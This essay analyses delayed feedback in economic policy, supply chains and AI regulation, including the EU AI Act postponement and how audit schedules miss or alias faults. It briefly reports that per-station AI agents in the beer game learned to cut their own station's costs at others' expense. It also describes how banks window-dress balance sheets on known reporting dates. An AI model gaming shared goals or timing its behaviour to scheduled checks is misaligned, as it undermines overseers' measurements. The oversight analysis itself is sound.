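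A smaller policy can reduce fluctuations with a weaker negative correlation between its effects and the disturbance. If that correlation is ρ, the best policy size is −ρ times the size of the disturbance, which removes a share ρ² of the variance. For example, when ρ is −0.5, the best policy is half the size of the disturbance and removes a quarter of the variance.

Delay matters because it weakens the correlation. Suppose income rises and falls in a regular cycle of length P, and the policy produces an equal and opposite wave after a lag L. The correlation is then −cos(360° × L ÷ P), which is −1 with no lag, −0.5 when the lag is a sixth of the cycle, and zero when it is a quarter.

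| Lag, as a share of the cycle | Lag in a five-year cycle | Correlation | Swing left by a full-size policy | Swing left by the best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 5 months | −0.87 | 52% | 50% |
| 1/8 | 7.5 months | −0.71 | 77% | 71% |
| 1/6 | 10 months | −0.5 | 100% | 87% |
| 1/5 | 12 months | −0.31 | 118% | 95% |
| 1/4 | 15 months | 0 | 141% | 100% (no policy) |
| 1/2 | 30 months | 1 | 200% | 100% (no policy) |

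In a five-year cycle, a full-size policy stops helping once it lags by ten months, and beyond 15 months no correction of any size helps. Friedman's disputed estimate of the average lag for monetary policy is 16 months, just past the second limit. A 16-month lag would be tolerable against a slump that lasted a decade.

These limits assume the policymaker simply counteracts an old reading. A policymaker who could forecast the cycle could do better, and even a crude forecast helps.

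### Phillips's three kinds of correction

Bill Phillips, a New Zealand engineer who became an economist in London, brought such forecasting and the rest of control theory into economic policy. Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, credits Phillips's 1954 and 1957 articles with starting the mathematical study of how policy should respond to an economy that changes over time.

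Phillips's 1954 article, *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy*, took three kinds of correction from engineering. *Proportional* policy responds to the present shortfall in output. *Integral* policy responds to the shortfall added up over time, so it keeps increasing while output stays low. *Derivative* policy responds to how fast output is changing, so it acts as a simple forecast.

In a model where people spend 75 pence of every extra pound they earn, a lasting fall in demand of £1 billion eventually lowers output by £4 billion. A proportional policy that adds 50 pence of spending for each pound of shortfall cuts the loss to £1.33 billion but can't remove it. Integral policy removes the whole loss, but it keeps spending in response to past shortfalls after output has recovered, so output can easily overshoot.

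The economist Stephen Turnovsky later expressed the limit on integral policy as

(1 − c) × [β + α(1 − c)] > γ

Here c is the share of extra income that people spend, and γ is the strength of the policy. The speeds α and β describe how quickly production follows demand and how quickly actual spending follows the policymaker's intentions. Each speed is 1 divided by the average lag in years. If production takes three months to respond (α = 4) and c is 0.75, a policy with a three-month lag (β = 4) stays stable up to a strength of 0.25 × (4 + 1) = 1.25. With a two-year lag (β = 0.5), the limit falls to 0.25 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.375. At that limit, the policy would keep output swinging in a cycle of almost nine years, slow enough that people could mistake it for a natural feature of the economy.

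Combining the three kinds of correction allows a stronger policy. With the two-year lag, adding proportional and derivative corrections, each with a strength of 0.5, raises the limit on the integral correction from 0.375 to 1.875. But the derivative correction needs accurate data, because a small error in two successive output figures can make steady output look as if it is falling.

Turnovsky's condition, like Phillips's 1954 models, assumes that a policy starts to have some effect at once and builds up gradually. Real policies often have no effect for a while. In *Stabilisation policy and the time-forms of lagged responses* (1957), Phillips used electronic simulators and the Nyquist criterion to study more realistic lags, and found stabilisation more complex than his earlier article had suggested. If the same integral policy has no effect for a fixed period and then takes full effect, the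 permissible strength falls to about 1.04 for a delay of three months and 0.15 for two years. A government that knew its average lag but not its shape could therefore choose a policy more than twice as strong as is permissible.

### Sensible rules with bad results

In *Pitfalls in Contracyclical Policies* (1961), William Baumol warned that rules that look reasonable can make cycles worse. To illustrate, suppose that without any policy, each quarter's gap between actual and normal output is 1.6 times the last gap minus 0.8 times the one before. Output then swings in cycles of about three and a half years, each roughly a fifth the size of the previous one.

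Now the government spends an extra 30 pence for every pound by which output fell short two quarters ago, and cuts spending by the same rule in a boom. This makes each swing about 50% larger than the last. If the government responds to last quarter's gap instead, the swings shrink by 11% a quarter, as they do without a policy, but the cycle shortens to about two years. If it responds to last quarter's *change* in the gap, the swings shrink by 29% a quarter. All three rules have the same strength and differ only in what the government measures and when.

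Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Friedman and others wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate, with no response to booms or slumps. Cooper and Fischer compared that policy with feedback rules in a model where part of each period's gap in output carries over to the next and random shocks keep arriving. Weak feedback always did better than constant growth. If half of the gap carries over, the variance of the gap is 1.33 times that of the shocks under constant growth, and the best feedback rule reduces this ratio to 1. If 80% carries over, the best rule reduces the ratio from 2.78 to 1.

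Cooper and Fischer also found that longer lags call for stronger policy. When half of the gap carries over to the next period, lengthening the average policy lag from one period to four quadruples the best response to the latest change in output. This seems to contradict the discussion above because, in their model, a policy has part of its effect in the period when the government adopts it. The government can therefore make up for a slow policy by applying it strongly and reversing it later. It could not do this if the policy had no effect for the first year.

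Cooper and Fischer's case for vigorous policy also weakens when they let the lags in their model vary at random. Changes in output then indicate the underlying shocks less reliably, so the best response to those changes is weaker. Weak feedback still helps in that version of the model, so their results support cautious intervention more than inaction.

### Why some fluctuations have to grow

Even a well-chosen rule that reduces swings at some frequencies enlarges them at others, a trade-off that Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories derived in the 1940s. It can be measured by dividing the size of the swing under the policy by its size without the policy at each frequency, then taking the logarithm of the ratio. The result is negative where the policy reduces swings and positive where it enlarges them. In a stable loop with a delay, whose errors don't grow by themselves, these numbers add up to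 zero over all frequencies. Engineers call this total *Bode's integral*. Stein, who analysed the X-29's controls, compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who has to pile the dirt somewhere.

Suppose a central bank halves every fluctuation in output that takes longer than five years, which means all frequencies below 0.2 cycles a year. In exchange, it has to amplify faster fluctuations. It could double those that take between two and a half and five years (0.2 to 0.4 cycles a year), or enlarge all those that take between about seven months and five years by 10%. Spreading the amplification is usually better, but requires a bank that can react in well under seven months. A slow overseer has to concentrate the amplification in fluctuations only a little faster than the ones it reduces.

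The delay makes the trade-off exact. With its four-week delay, the earlier overseer reduced a two-year swing but enlarged a 21-week one. Without the delay, it would have reduced both and enlarged no swing of any length.

Despite Bode's integral, a policy still reduces total variance if most disturbances are slow and the policy enlarges only the fast fluctuations, which are small to begin with. The result applies to fixed rules that respond in proportion to a reading of the system. William Brock, Steven Durlauf and Giacomo Rondina have extended it to economies in which people form expectations about policy, and found that monetary rules face similar trade-offs.

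### Evidence from real economies

In *Fifteen Years of Aggressive Discretionary Fiscal Policy*, Hall (2023) compared US budgets with the *output gap*, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. Hall separated *automatic stabilisers*, such as tax receipts that fall in a recession, from deliberate changes to taxes and spending. A positive correlation between the budget balance and the gap means the government saves in booms and borrows in slumps.

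| Correlation with the output gap | 1965–2007 | 2008–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stabilisers | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Deliberate changes | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Hall concluded that before 2008 deliberate policy worked against the automatic stabilisers about as often as it reinforced them, and probably cancelled most of their benefit. In 1982, for example, output was 5.7% below its sustainable level, yet the budget, excluding interest payments and automatic effects, had a surplus of 0.8% of GDP.

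Neither row of the table establishes whether policy calmed or amplified fluctuations. The figures for the automatic stabilisers are close to 1 largely because the Congressional Budget Office calculates the stabilisers from the output gap. The figures for deliberate policy have a deeper problem, because Hall compared budgets with actual output, while Friedman's X is the output that would have occurred without the policy. A good thermostat keeps a house at nearly the same temperature all winter, so the furnace's heat hardly correlates with the indoor temperature, even though the furnace keeps the house warm.

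Friedman's condition, rewritten in terms of observed output, implies that a policy uncorrelated with observed output must have reduced its variance. If budgets affected output immediately, a correlation of 0.09 would therefore be a sign of modest success. But they affect it later and by uncertain amounts, so the correlation is compatible with either success or failure.

In *What Ends Recessions?* (1994), Christina and David Romer used simulations to estimate how American recoveries since the Second World War would have gone without changes in policy. They found that cuts in interest rates explained nearly all of the unusually fast growth early in recoveries. Deliberate fiscal changes rarely came before the economy had reached its lowest point, and they were usually small. But the Romers also found that expansionary policies had sometimes added a good deal to growth when the economy did not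 need it.

In *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion* (2003), Antonio Fatás and Ilian Mihov studied 91 countries and found that governments that changed fiscal policy aggressively had much less stable economies. Each extra percentage point of volatility caused this way cut growth by more than 0.8 percentage points. Fatás and Mihov isolated the changes in spending that were not responses to the state of the economy, so although their findings agree with Friedman's algebra, they aren't evidence about late corrections.

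In monetary policy, a clear failure came from a correction that was too weak. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated in 2000 that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only 0.83 points for each point of expected inflation before 1979, and by 2.15 points afterwards. Before 1979, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing therefore fell as inflation rose, which encouraged more spending. Athanasios Orphanides instead blames the pre-1979 inflation on the Federal Reserve responding too strongly to estimates of the output gap that later proved badly wrong. He and Simon van Norden found that revisions to such estimates are about as large as the gap itself. On his account, a weaker response to the gap would have been safer.

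After 1983, the standard deviation of annual growth in the American economy fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. James Stock and Mark Watson attributed 20% to 30% of this decline to better policy and most of the rest to good luck. These studies suggest that monetary policy has probably calmed the economy since the 1980s and that the record of deliberate fiscal policy is mixed. They give little support to the idea that late corrections have driven the business cycle, although that is partly because we can't observe what would have happened without the policy.

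The pandemic showed that a government may also not know how strong its correction is. According to Hall, Congress passed four relief laws in March and April 2020, but the Congressional Budget Office published its estimate of their effects only in September. The office expected each dollar added to the deficit to raise output by 58 cents, with a range from 36 cents for loans to employers up to 88 cents for aid to states and cities. One part of the calculation had a margin of error of about 80% either way.

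### Corrections that begin before a decision

A common reply to Friedman is that much of the stabilisation happens without anyone having to decide on it. *Fiscal Policy and Macroeconomic Stability* (Debrun and Kapoor, 2010) describes how tax receipts fall roughly in line with national income, while most public spending stays the same and unemployment benefits rise. As soon as their incomes fall, people have more money to spend than they otherwise would, without a forecast or a vote. Friedman himself proposed a budget in his 1948 framework that would respond automatically to booms and slumps, and he expected it to keep short-run fluctuations tolerable.

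Automatic stabilisers are well timed, but they may be too small. Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl estimated that taxes and benefits absorb 38% of a general fall in incomes in the European Union and 32% in the United States. After the 2020 recession, the automatic effect on the US budget was 2.9% of GDP over two years by Hall's figures, compared with 21.2% for deliberate measures. Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis found in a simulated American economy that the existing stabilisers did little to steady total output but did steady consumption. They also found that the stabilisers mattered more when interest rates could not fall any further.

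People who expect a correction can also react before it is made. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the bank announced a plan to buy the bonds of troubled governments. It bought no bonds under the plan, but the interest rate on Spain's ten-year debt fell from more than 7% in July to just over 5% by the end of the year, as investors acted on what they thought the bank would do.

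This reply holds only if people believe in the correction, and even then they can respond in unhelpful ways. Shoppers who expect a cut in sales tax next month may put off buying until then, which deepens the slump that the cut is meant to end.

### Did the EU overcorrect on AI?

The EU's treatment of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, looks at first like an overshoot, because the EU adopted a strict law, the AI Act, in 2024 and retreated two years later. In mid-2026, the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that delayed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028.

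The high-risk duties had not yet begun, so legislators had no effect to observe, and this was not overcorrection through lag. Overcorrection would have required the duties to come into force and push something too far, such as the cost of compliance, and legislators to then measure the damage and reverse course.

The timing doesn't fit a swing caused by the overseer's own corrections either. In the simple delayed loop, such a swing lasts at least about four times the total delay. The Commission proposed the high-risk rules in April 2021, and most will now take effect 80 months later, so a full swing would last at least about 27 years, with about 13 years between peak strictness and peak leniency. The Commission proposed the postponement only 16 months after the EU published the law. The 2021 date also counts against the related story that Europe panicked over ChatGPT and later calmed down,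 because the Commission proposed the rules more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

A more ordinary explanation is better supported: the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these official standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Delay mattered here because an implementation lag held up the first correction, not because old information led to an excessive one.

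Politics explains much of the rest. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), by the public-policy scholar Philip Haynes, connects the changes with a debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. Banks had an interest in more time, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that they were pleased to get it. The same regulation also made the law stricter by banning sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Companies still had to tell customers, from August 2026, when they were dealing with a chatbot. This mix of looser and stricter rules is easier to explain as bargaining over several aims than as a response to a single judgement that the law had gone too far.

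One version of the overcorrection explanation remains possible. Companies can estimate their costs before a law applies, so legislators may have been responding to a forecast of the burden, through a much faster loop than the one from proposal to effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act does demand too much of high-risk systems, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gained time. If legislators had concluded that the duties were too strong, they would more naturally have weakened them. They mostly kept the duties, with some simplification for smaller organisations, and changed the dates.

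Friedman's test leaves out some of the harm from postponement because it measures only fluctuations in the thing being controlled. Preston's measure of a good policy also penalises movements in the policy itself. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while a competitor that waited was given another 16 months. If companies expect the next deadline to move as well, fewer will prepare for it, and the duties could have less effect in December 2027 than lawmakers expect.

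## Preventing overreaction along a chain of decision-makers

Every loop so far has had a single overseer, but often several decision-makers act in sequence, each reacting to what the one before did. Shops order from wholesalers, who order from factories. AI developers report to evaluators and regulators, whose findings may prompt a legislature to act. Fluctuations can grow as orders or corrections pass along such a chain. This is called the *bullwhip effect*.

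The best evidence comes from supply chains, where researchers can count every order. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, describe a British dairy product whose weekly production orders had 7.68 times the variance of the retailer's demand, so the swings were nearly three times as large. They note that this amplification can disappear in company-wide figures covering many months.

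### One small rise in demand

The beer game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the 1960s to teach management students, recreates the effect in about 90 minutes. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive beer, fill orders and decide how much to order. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to come down, so everyone except the factory waits at least four weeks for a delivery. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much customers order.

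Customers want four cases a week at first. From week 5 they want eight, and nothing else changes for the rest of the game.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) analysed 11 beer distribution games played by students and executives. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 on average. Factories' orders peaked in week 20, at 32 cases a week, and had 5.5 times the variance of the retailers' orders. Stations ran out of beer, then received far too much and almost stopped ordering. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had and that Sterman had tuned by simulation.

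A full swing lasted 21 weeks, about five times the minimum delivery delay, which is typical of a loop whose own corrections cause the swings. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

### Neglecting what is already on its way

Sterman traced the swings mainly to players giving too little weight to the *supply line*, the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compared the players to a hungry person in a restaurant who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes and stops only when the first one arrives, by which time the kitchen is preparing several more.

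He modelled each player's order as

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to fix each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, so players behaved as if two-thirds of the beer on its way did not exist. Only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account.

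The best rule in Sterman's simulations had α = 1 and β = 1, so it corrected the whole shortage every week. Full correction works here, despite the earlier finding that a delayed loop needs gentle corrections, because the total of stock and supply line rises as soon as a player places an order. A player who watches that total is not working from an old reading. The late overseer in the first section, who subtracted 10 twice for the same error, made the same mistake as the beer players.

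Fu and Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon University found that people's performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. But a legislature may get only one or two chances to practise on any given problem.

### Four ordinary causes, and one that remains

Sensible decisions can also produce the effect. In 1997 Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified four operational causes:

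- *Forecast updating:* a station takes a rise in orders as a sign of higher demand to come, and orders extra stock to prepare for it.
- *Batching:* a station that orders once a month turns steady demand into one large order followed by nothing.
- *Rationing:* when goods are scarce, buyers ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it.
- *Price changes:* buyers stock up during a discount and then stop ordering.

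The semiconductor shortage of 2020 to 2022 shows how rationing can lead buyers to over-order. Arief (2026) recounts in *deepbullwhip* that a moderate rise in demand for electronics for remote work led to rounds of panic ordering and double-booking of factory capacity. A glut followed, and by 2023 memory chip prices had fallen by double-digit percentages.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether the effect would persist in a version of the beer game that removed these causes. Prices were constant, the factory had unlimited capacity, and ordering in batches saved no money. Weekly customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and the experimenters wrote this on a board for everyone to see. The best policy was to order whatever the customer had just ordered, which produces no amplification.

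The variance of orders still rose at 82% of the links between stations (27 of 33). All 44 students gave less weight to the supply line than to the stock on hand, on average about an eighth as much. Twenty logistics managers who played an informal version also gave the supply line less weight, and variance rose at 75% of their links, even though many already knew the game.

In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed every player the stock levels of all four stations. Variance then rose at 69% of links, and orders fluctuated less overall, with most of the benefit going to the distributor and the factory. But 42 of the 44 players still underweighted the supply line, and Croson and Donohue found no significant reduction in the size of the amplification across the chain as a whole.

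### How quickly the variance grows

The cost of forecast updating can be worked out exactly. Suppose a retailer keeps enough stock, including goods on order, to cover L weeks of expected demand, where L is the delivery time plus the week until the next order. The retailer expects demand to equal the average of the last p weeks. Each new week replaces the oldest one in that average, which moves the stock target by L/p times the difference between them. The order has to replace what customers just bought and also cover the change in the target:

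order = newest demand + (L ÷ p) × (newest demand − demand p weeks earlier)

If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variance of orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times that of demand, which multiplies out to

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Frank Chen and colleagues published this ratio in 2000 as a minimum, because retailers who also keep revising their safety stock add more variance. With L = 4 and p = 5, the ratio is 3.88.

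| Delay L | Weeks averaged, p | Variance ratio | Weeks until the average fully reflects a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.88 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.12 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.48 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.12 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.48 | 20 |

Halving the delay reduces the variability of orders exactly as much as doubling the averaging period, because the effect depends only on L/p, the delay divided by the averaging period. But a longer averaging period also makes the retailer slower to notice a real change in demand, which a shorter delay does not. If the retailer knows the true average demand, and so has no reason to update the forecast, orders vary exactly as much as demand at any delay.

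The formula is valid only if demand is independent from week to week. Petropoulos and colleagues report that for some other patterns, such as demand that tends to alternate between high and low, a longer delay can reduce the variance of orders, though it always makes stock levels more variable.

Amplification compounds along a chain. If four stations each apply this rule with L = 4 and p = 5 to the orders they receive, and can cancel or return goods, the last station's orders have about 627 times the variance of customer demand. If all four base their forecasts on customer demand instead, each adds its own adjustment without magnifying the earlier ones, and the last station's orders have only about 28 times the variance. Sharing customer demand data removes most, but not all, of the amplification in this model.

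### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four stations to language models and compared them with student teams at Georgia Tech. With a spending cap and shared data on customer demand, Llama 4 Maverick had costs 67% below the human average. The best setup, which the researchers identify as Qwen-3 4B, had costs 80% below that average.

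The AI agents outperformed a typical human team, but by less than the difference in averages, because a few human teams spent far more than the rest. The 11 student teams in the 20-week comparison spent $3,207 on average, but the median team spent $1,735. Four teams spent less than Llama's average of $1,063, and the best team spent about $696, close to the best AI setup's $652.

The models were also inconsistent. Over 30 repeats of the same 25-week game without the extra help, the standard deviation of costs was between 26% and 52% of the average, depending on the model. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in its worst run. Costs varied even more between student teams, but those teams were made up of different people, while each model's runs all used the same instructions.

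Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency the *agent bullwhip*. The retailer's orders in a given week varied little from run to run, but the factory's varied a lot, and the variation grew as the game went on. This happened even when customers wanted exactly four cases every week. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts at each decision did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a stable ordering rule and sometimes ignored goods already on their way, so asking again often produced the same mistake.

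A spending cap cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. Training the model on feedback that covered the whole chain cut the average cost by 40% and halved the relative variation. But training a separate model for each station on that station's costs alone made the chain perform worse than with no training, because each model learned to lower its own station's costs at the others' expense.

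In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) found much stronger amplification with three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the far end of the chain. When a simple program passed on each order unchanged, the variance of the retailer's orders equalled that of customer demand. The main cause of the amplification was batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although ordering in bulk saved them no money.

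This was a pilot with only three demand patterns and 12 periods per game. When Amar repeated some games with identical demand, one ratio went from 8 to 134. The study is therefore good evidence that these models amplified demand, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly any one of them does so.

Newer models can avoid the effect in calm conditions. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol in a similar chain and told them how customer demand varied. In normal weather, orders fluctuated less than demand at every station. Three of the models took into account roughly half to nine-tenths of the supply line, compared with about a third for Sterman's players.

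The researchers then warned all four stations that a typhoon might close the port that supplied the importer. Three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a simple rule based on the expected shortage would have. The warning raised average costs for all four models, though the increase was statistically clear only for Opus and Sonnet. Sonnet, which took the least account of stock already on order, lost the most. Its importer ordered more while the port was closed.

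Part of the trouble came from every station preparing for the same event. Joo and colleagues also simulated stations that followed fixed rules. Average costs hardly changed when only the importer stocked up to cover the expected shortage, but rose by about 10% when all four stations did, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before the port closed.

### From supply chains to layers of oversight

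None of these studies examined AI oversight, so applying their findings to a chain of developer, evaluator, regulator and legislature is an inference. In both settings, each layer often learns about a problem through the layer below, after a delay, and may respond before earlier responses have had any effect.

Some of the ordinary causes have plausible counterparts in AI regulation. A regulator might mistake a cluster of incidents for a trend. A legislature that expects to pass only one AI law in several years has a reason to put every measure it wants into that law, which is a form of batching. An agency that expects lawmakers to cut its request for new powers might ask for more than it needs, as buyers do during a shortage.

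Information can weaken as well as strengthen on its way up a chain of decision-makers. Warnings inside OpenAI weakened in this way before the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator worried about overreaction might make that problem worse by softening a report that was already too mild.

The effects of rules also add up less reliably than cases of beer do. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks before the duties in California's SB 53 began. Both laws require incident reports, but making a developer report the same incident twice does not double its safety or transparency. Overreaction is more likely when each new rule adds a separate effect, such as another round of testing or another restriction on use.

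### A second rule before the first has worked

Suppose AI products cause 100 serious incidents a quarter, and each week of compulsory testing before release prevents five of them. Below 60 incidents, further testing costs more than it is worth. In January a regulator requires eight weeks of testing, which is the right amount. Companies take nine months to comply, and the effect takes another three to appear in the incident figures.

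In July the incident count is still 100, so the legislature concludes that the regulator has failed and requires another eight weeks of waiting. The count falls to 60 the following January and to 20 by July, when every release has to wait 16 weeks. If the regulator and the legislature then both repeal their own rules in response to complaints, incidents will return to 100.

The legislature could have avoided this by subtracting the expected effect of *pending corrections*, the ones that decision-makers have adopted but that have not yet taken effect. The first rule should prevent 40 incidents a quarter, so the legislature should compare the target with the latest count minus 40:

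| Count in July | Expected once the first rule works | Extra testing if the legislature ignores the first rule | Extra testing if it counts the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 4 weeks | None; shorten the first rule by 4 weeks |
| 100 | 60 | 8 weeks | None |
| 120 | 80 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |

The legislature can count a pending rule's expected effect without waiting to see whether the rule works. If incidents have risen to 120, it should still act in July, but require only a third of the testing it would otherwise have required. If it has reason to think companies will ignore the first rule, it should subtract less than 40.

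To do this, the legislature needs a list of pending rules, with the date each should start to work and an estimate of its effect. Croson and Donohue's second experiment suggests that making information available isn't enough, since nearly all the players continued to neglect the supply line. Putting the adjusted figure next to the latest count in every report would probably be better. Joo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI agents, showing each agent its stock and its goods on order as a single total.

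Sharing the raw data addresses a different problem, in which each layer repeats the same adjustment. Suppose an evaluator sees ten new incidents, assumes that companies hide some, and reports 15. A regulator who makes the same allowance tells the legislature to expect about 22, and the legislature plans for 34. If everyone can see the original ten and the reason for each adjustment, they can make the allowance only once. But more data is not always better. Long and colleagues found that the current week's customer demand helped every model they tested, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility made the more advanced models perform worse than they did with the current figure alone. Agreeing which layer will respond to a given problem may also help. In the typhoon simulations, three of the four stations did best by leaving the preparations to the importer.

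Smaller steps help when nobody knows how well a correction will work. In a supply chain, if a station knows the average demand and each week orders enough to close only half of any remaining gap, the variance of its orders is a third of the variance of demand. But stock then takes longer to recover, as Arief notes.

The regulator in the example faces the same choice. If each week of testing might prevent between three and ten incidents, an eight-week rule could leave between 20 and 76, while a four-week rule would leave between 60 and 88 and so could not overshoot. But if each week prevents five incidents, as expected, the count will settle at 80 under the four-week rule, and the regulator will need another year for a second four-week step to work. During that year, about 80 incidents would occur that the full rule would have prevented. Whether the smaller step is worth it depends on how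 serious those incidents are and how hard it would be to undo a rule that went too far.

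## Setting the interval between audits

Many readings in a chain of oversight arrive on a schedule, such as yearly audits or quarterly reports. The overseer learns nothing between readings, so the schedule adds to the total delay. The schedule can also create patterns in the readings that don't exist in the system.

### A false slow cycle

Suppose the share of harmful answers from a chatbot swings between 1% and 5% every ten months, and an auditor measures it once a year, starting at a peak. By the second audit, the share has completed one full swing and a fifth of another. Each later audit again catches it a fifth of a swing further on. The readings, in per cent, are

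5.0, 3.6, 1.4, 1.4, 3.6, 5.0

The auditor sees one smooth fall and recovery over five years, but the share has gone through six swings. Engineers call this *aliasing*, and it also makes wagon wheels in old films seem to turn slowly backwards. A 15-month cycle would produce the same readings, because each audit would come a fifth of a swing before the cycle repeats instead of a fifth after. A 12-month cycle would produce readings that never change.

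According to the *sampling theorem*, which Claude Shannon published in 1949, regular readings can capture a changing quantity completely only if they come more than twice in each cycle of its fastest movement. With fewer than two, a slower wave always fits the same points, and the auditor can't tell from the readings which wave is real. With exactly two, the auditor might catch every peak and trough, or might catch the midpoint every time and see no movement. Audits every T months can therefore follow only cycles longer than 2T months. For yearly audits the limit is two years, and following the chatbot's ten-month cycle would require audits less than five months apart.

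The theorem assumes exact readings and an endless record, so real auditors need more readings than the minimum it gives. Engineers also smooth out fast changes before sampling. If the auditor recorded the average share over the previous 12 months instead of the share on one day, the false five-year cycle would shrink to about 16% of its size.

Acting on a false cycle does harm. Suppose the company answers each yearly reading with an equal and opposite correction that works at once and lasts until the next audit. The correction's correlation with the real swing is only about −0.13, far from the −0.5 that Friedman's test requires for a correction this large, so the variance of the harmful share rises by about 75%. The false cycle also misleads anyone looking for the cause. The swings a loop produces last about four times its total delay, so the real ten-month swing suggests a delay of two and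 a half months, but an auditor who timed the false swing would estimate a delay of 15 months.

Few problems in oversight repeat this regularly. For faults that simply start, and perhaps stop, simpler arithmetic is more useful.

### How long a fault waits for an audit

If a lasting fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it lasts half the audit interval on average before the next audit, and the whole interval at worst. A temporary fault may start and end between audits. An 18-day fault has an 18 in 365 chance, about 5%, of being present at a yearly audit.

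| Time between audits | Average wait for a lasting fault | Chance of catching an 18-day fault | Fastest cycle the audits can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 5% | Just over 24 months |
| 3 months | 6.5 weeks | 20% | Just over 6 months |
| 1 month | 15 days | 59% | Just over 2 months |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 100% | Just over 2 weeks |

A run of clean audits is weak evidence against short faults. If an 18-day fault occurs at a random time each year, there is a 78% chance that five yearly audits in a row will all miss it.

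These figures hold only if every audit finds every fault present. If each audit finds only half of the faults, the average wait until a lasting fault is found is one and a half intervals, or 18 months for yearly audits.

The recognition lag includes the wait for the next audit and the time the audit takes. If a yearly audit takes two months and the regulator receives the report a month later, the recognition lag averages nine months and can reach 15, and deciding what to do takes further time. A regulator whose correction starts a year after each yearly reading faces the same limits as the late overseer in the first section, with each step a year long.

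An overseer can choose the interval by working backwards from the longest time a fault can safely last. Suppose a company can survive a fault for ten days, and needs one day for an audit and three to decide on a repair and install it. Its audits can then be at most six days apart. Planning for the average wait, which is half the interval, would allow 12 days between audits, but half of the faults that persist until repaired would then last more than ten days.

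### What banks do on reporting dates

The faults discussed so far were unrelated to the audit dates. But people who know when an inspector is coming can prepare. Many banking rules use a bank's balance sheet on the last day of the quarter or year, and banks often shrink some of their business just before that day and expand it again afterwards. Supervisors call this *window dressing*.

Repos are short-term loans backed by securities. EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% in the few days before the end of a quarter and by 25% at the end of the year, according to earlier estimates collected in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024).

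The three economists then looked for the cause of the year-end fall. The world's most important banks have to hold extra capital, based on a score calculated largely from year-end figures. Crossing a threshold in the score changes the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk), so banks near a threshold gain most from looking smaller for a day. Naylor and colleagues used data on 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022 to compare those near a threshold with the rest, before and after the rule took effect in 2016.

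The two groups behaved much alike before the rule, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their privately traded derivatives far more at year-end than the other group did. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in these derivatives to the rule. That half had a face value of €30 trillion, around 5% of the global total, although the derivatives count for less than 7% of a bank's score. The results for repos pointed the same way but were less certain.

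Window dressing can change the outcome of supervision as well as the reported figures. According to one estimate that Naylor and colleagues cite, it lowered capital requirements for as many as 13 banks between 2014 and 2020 and kept three off the list of important banks.

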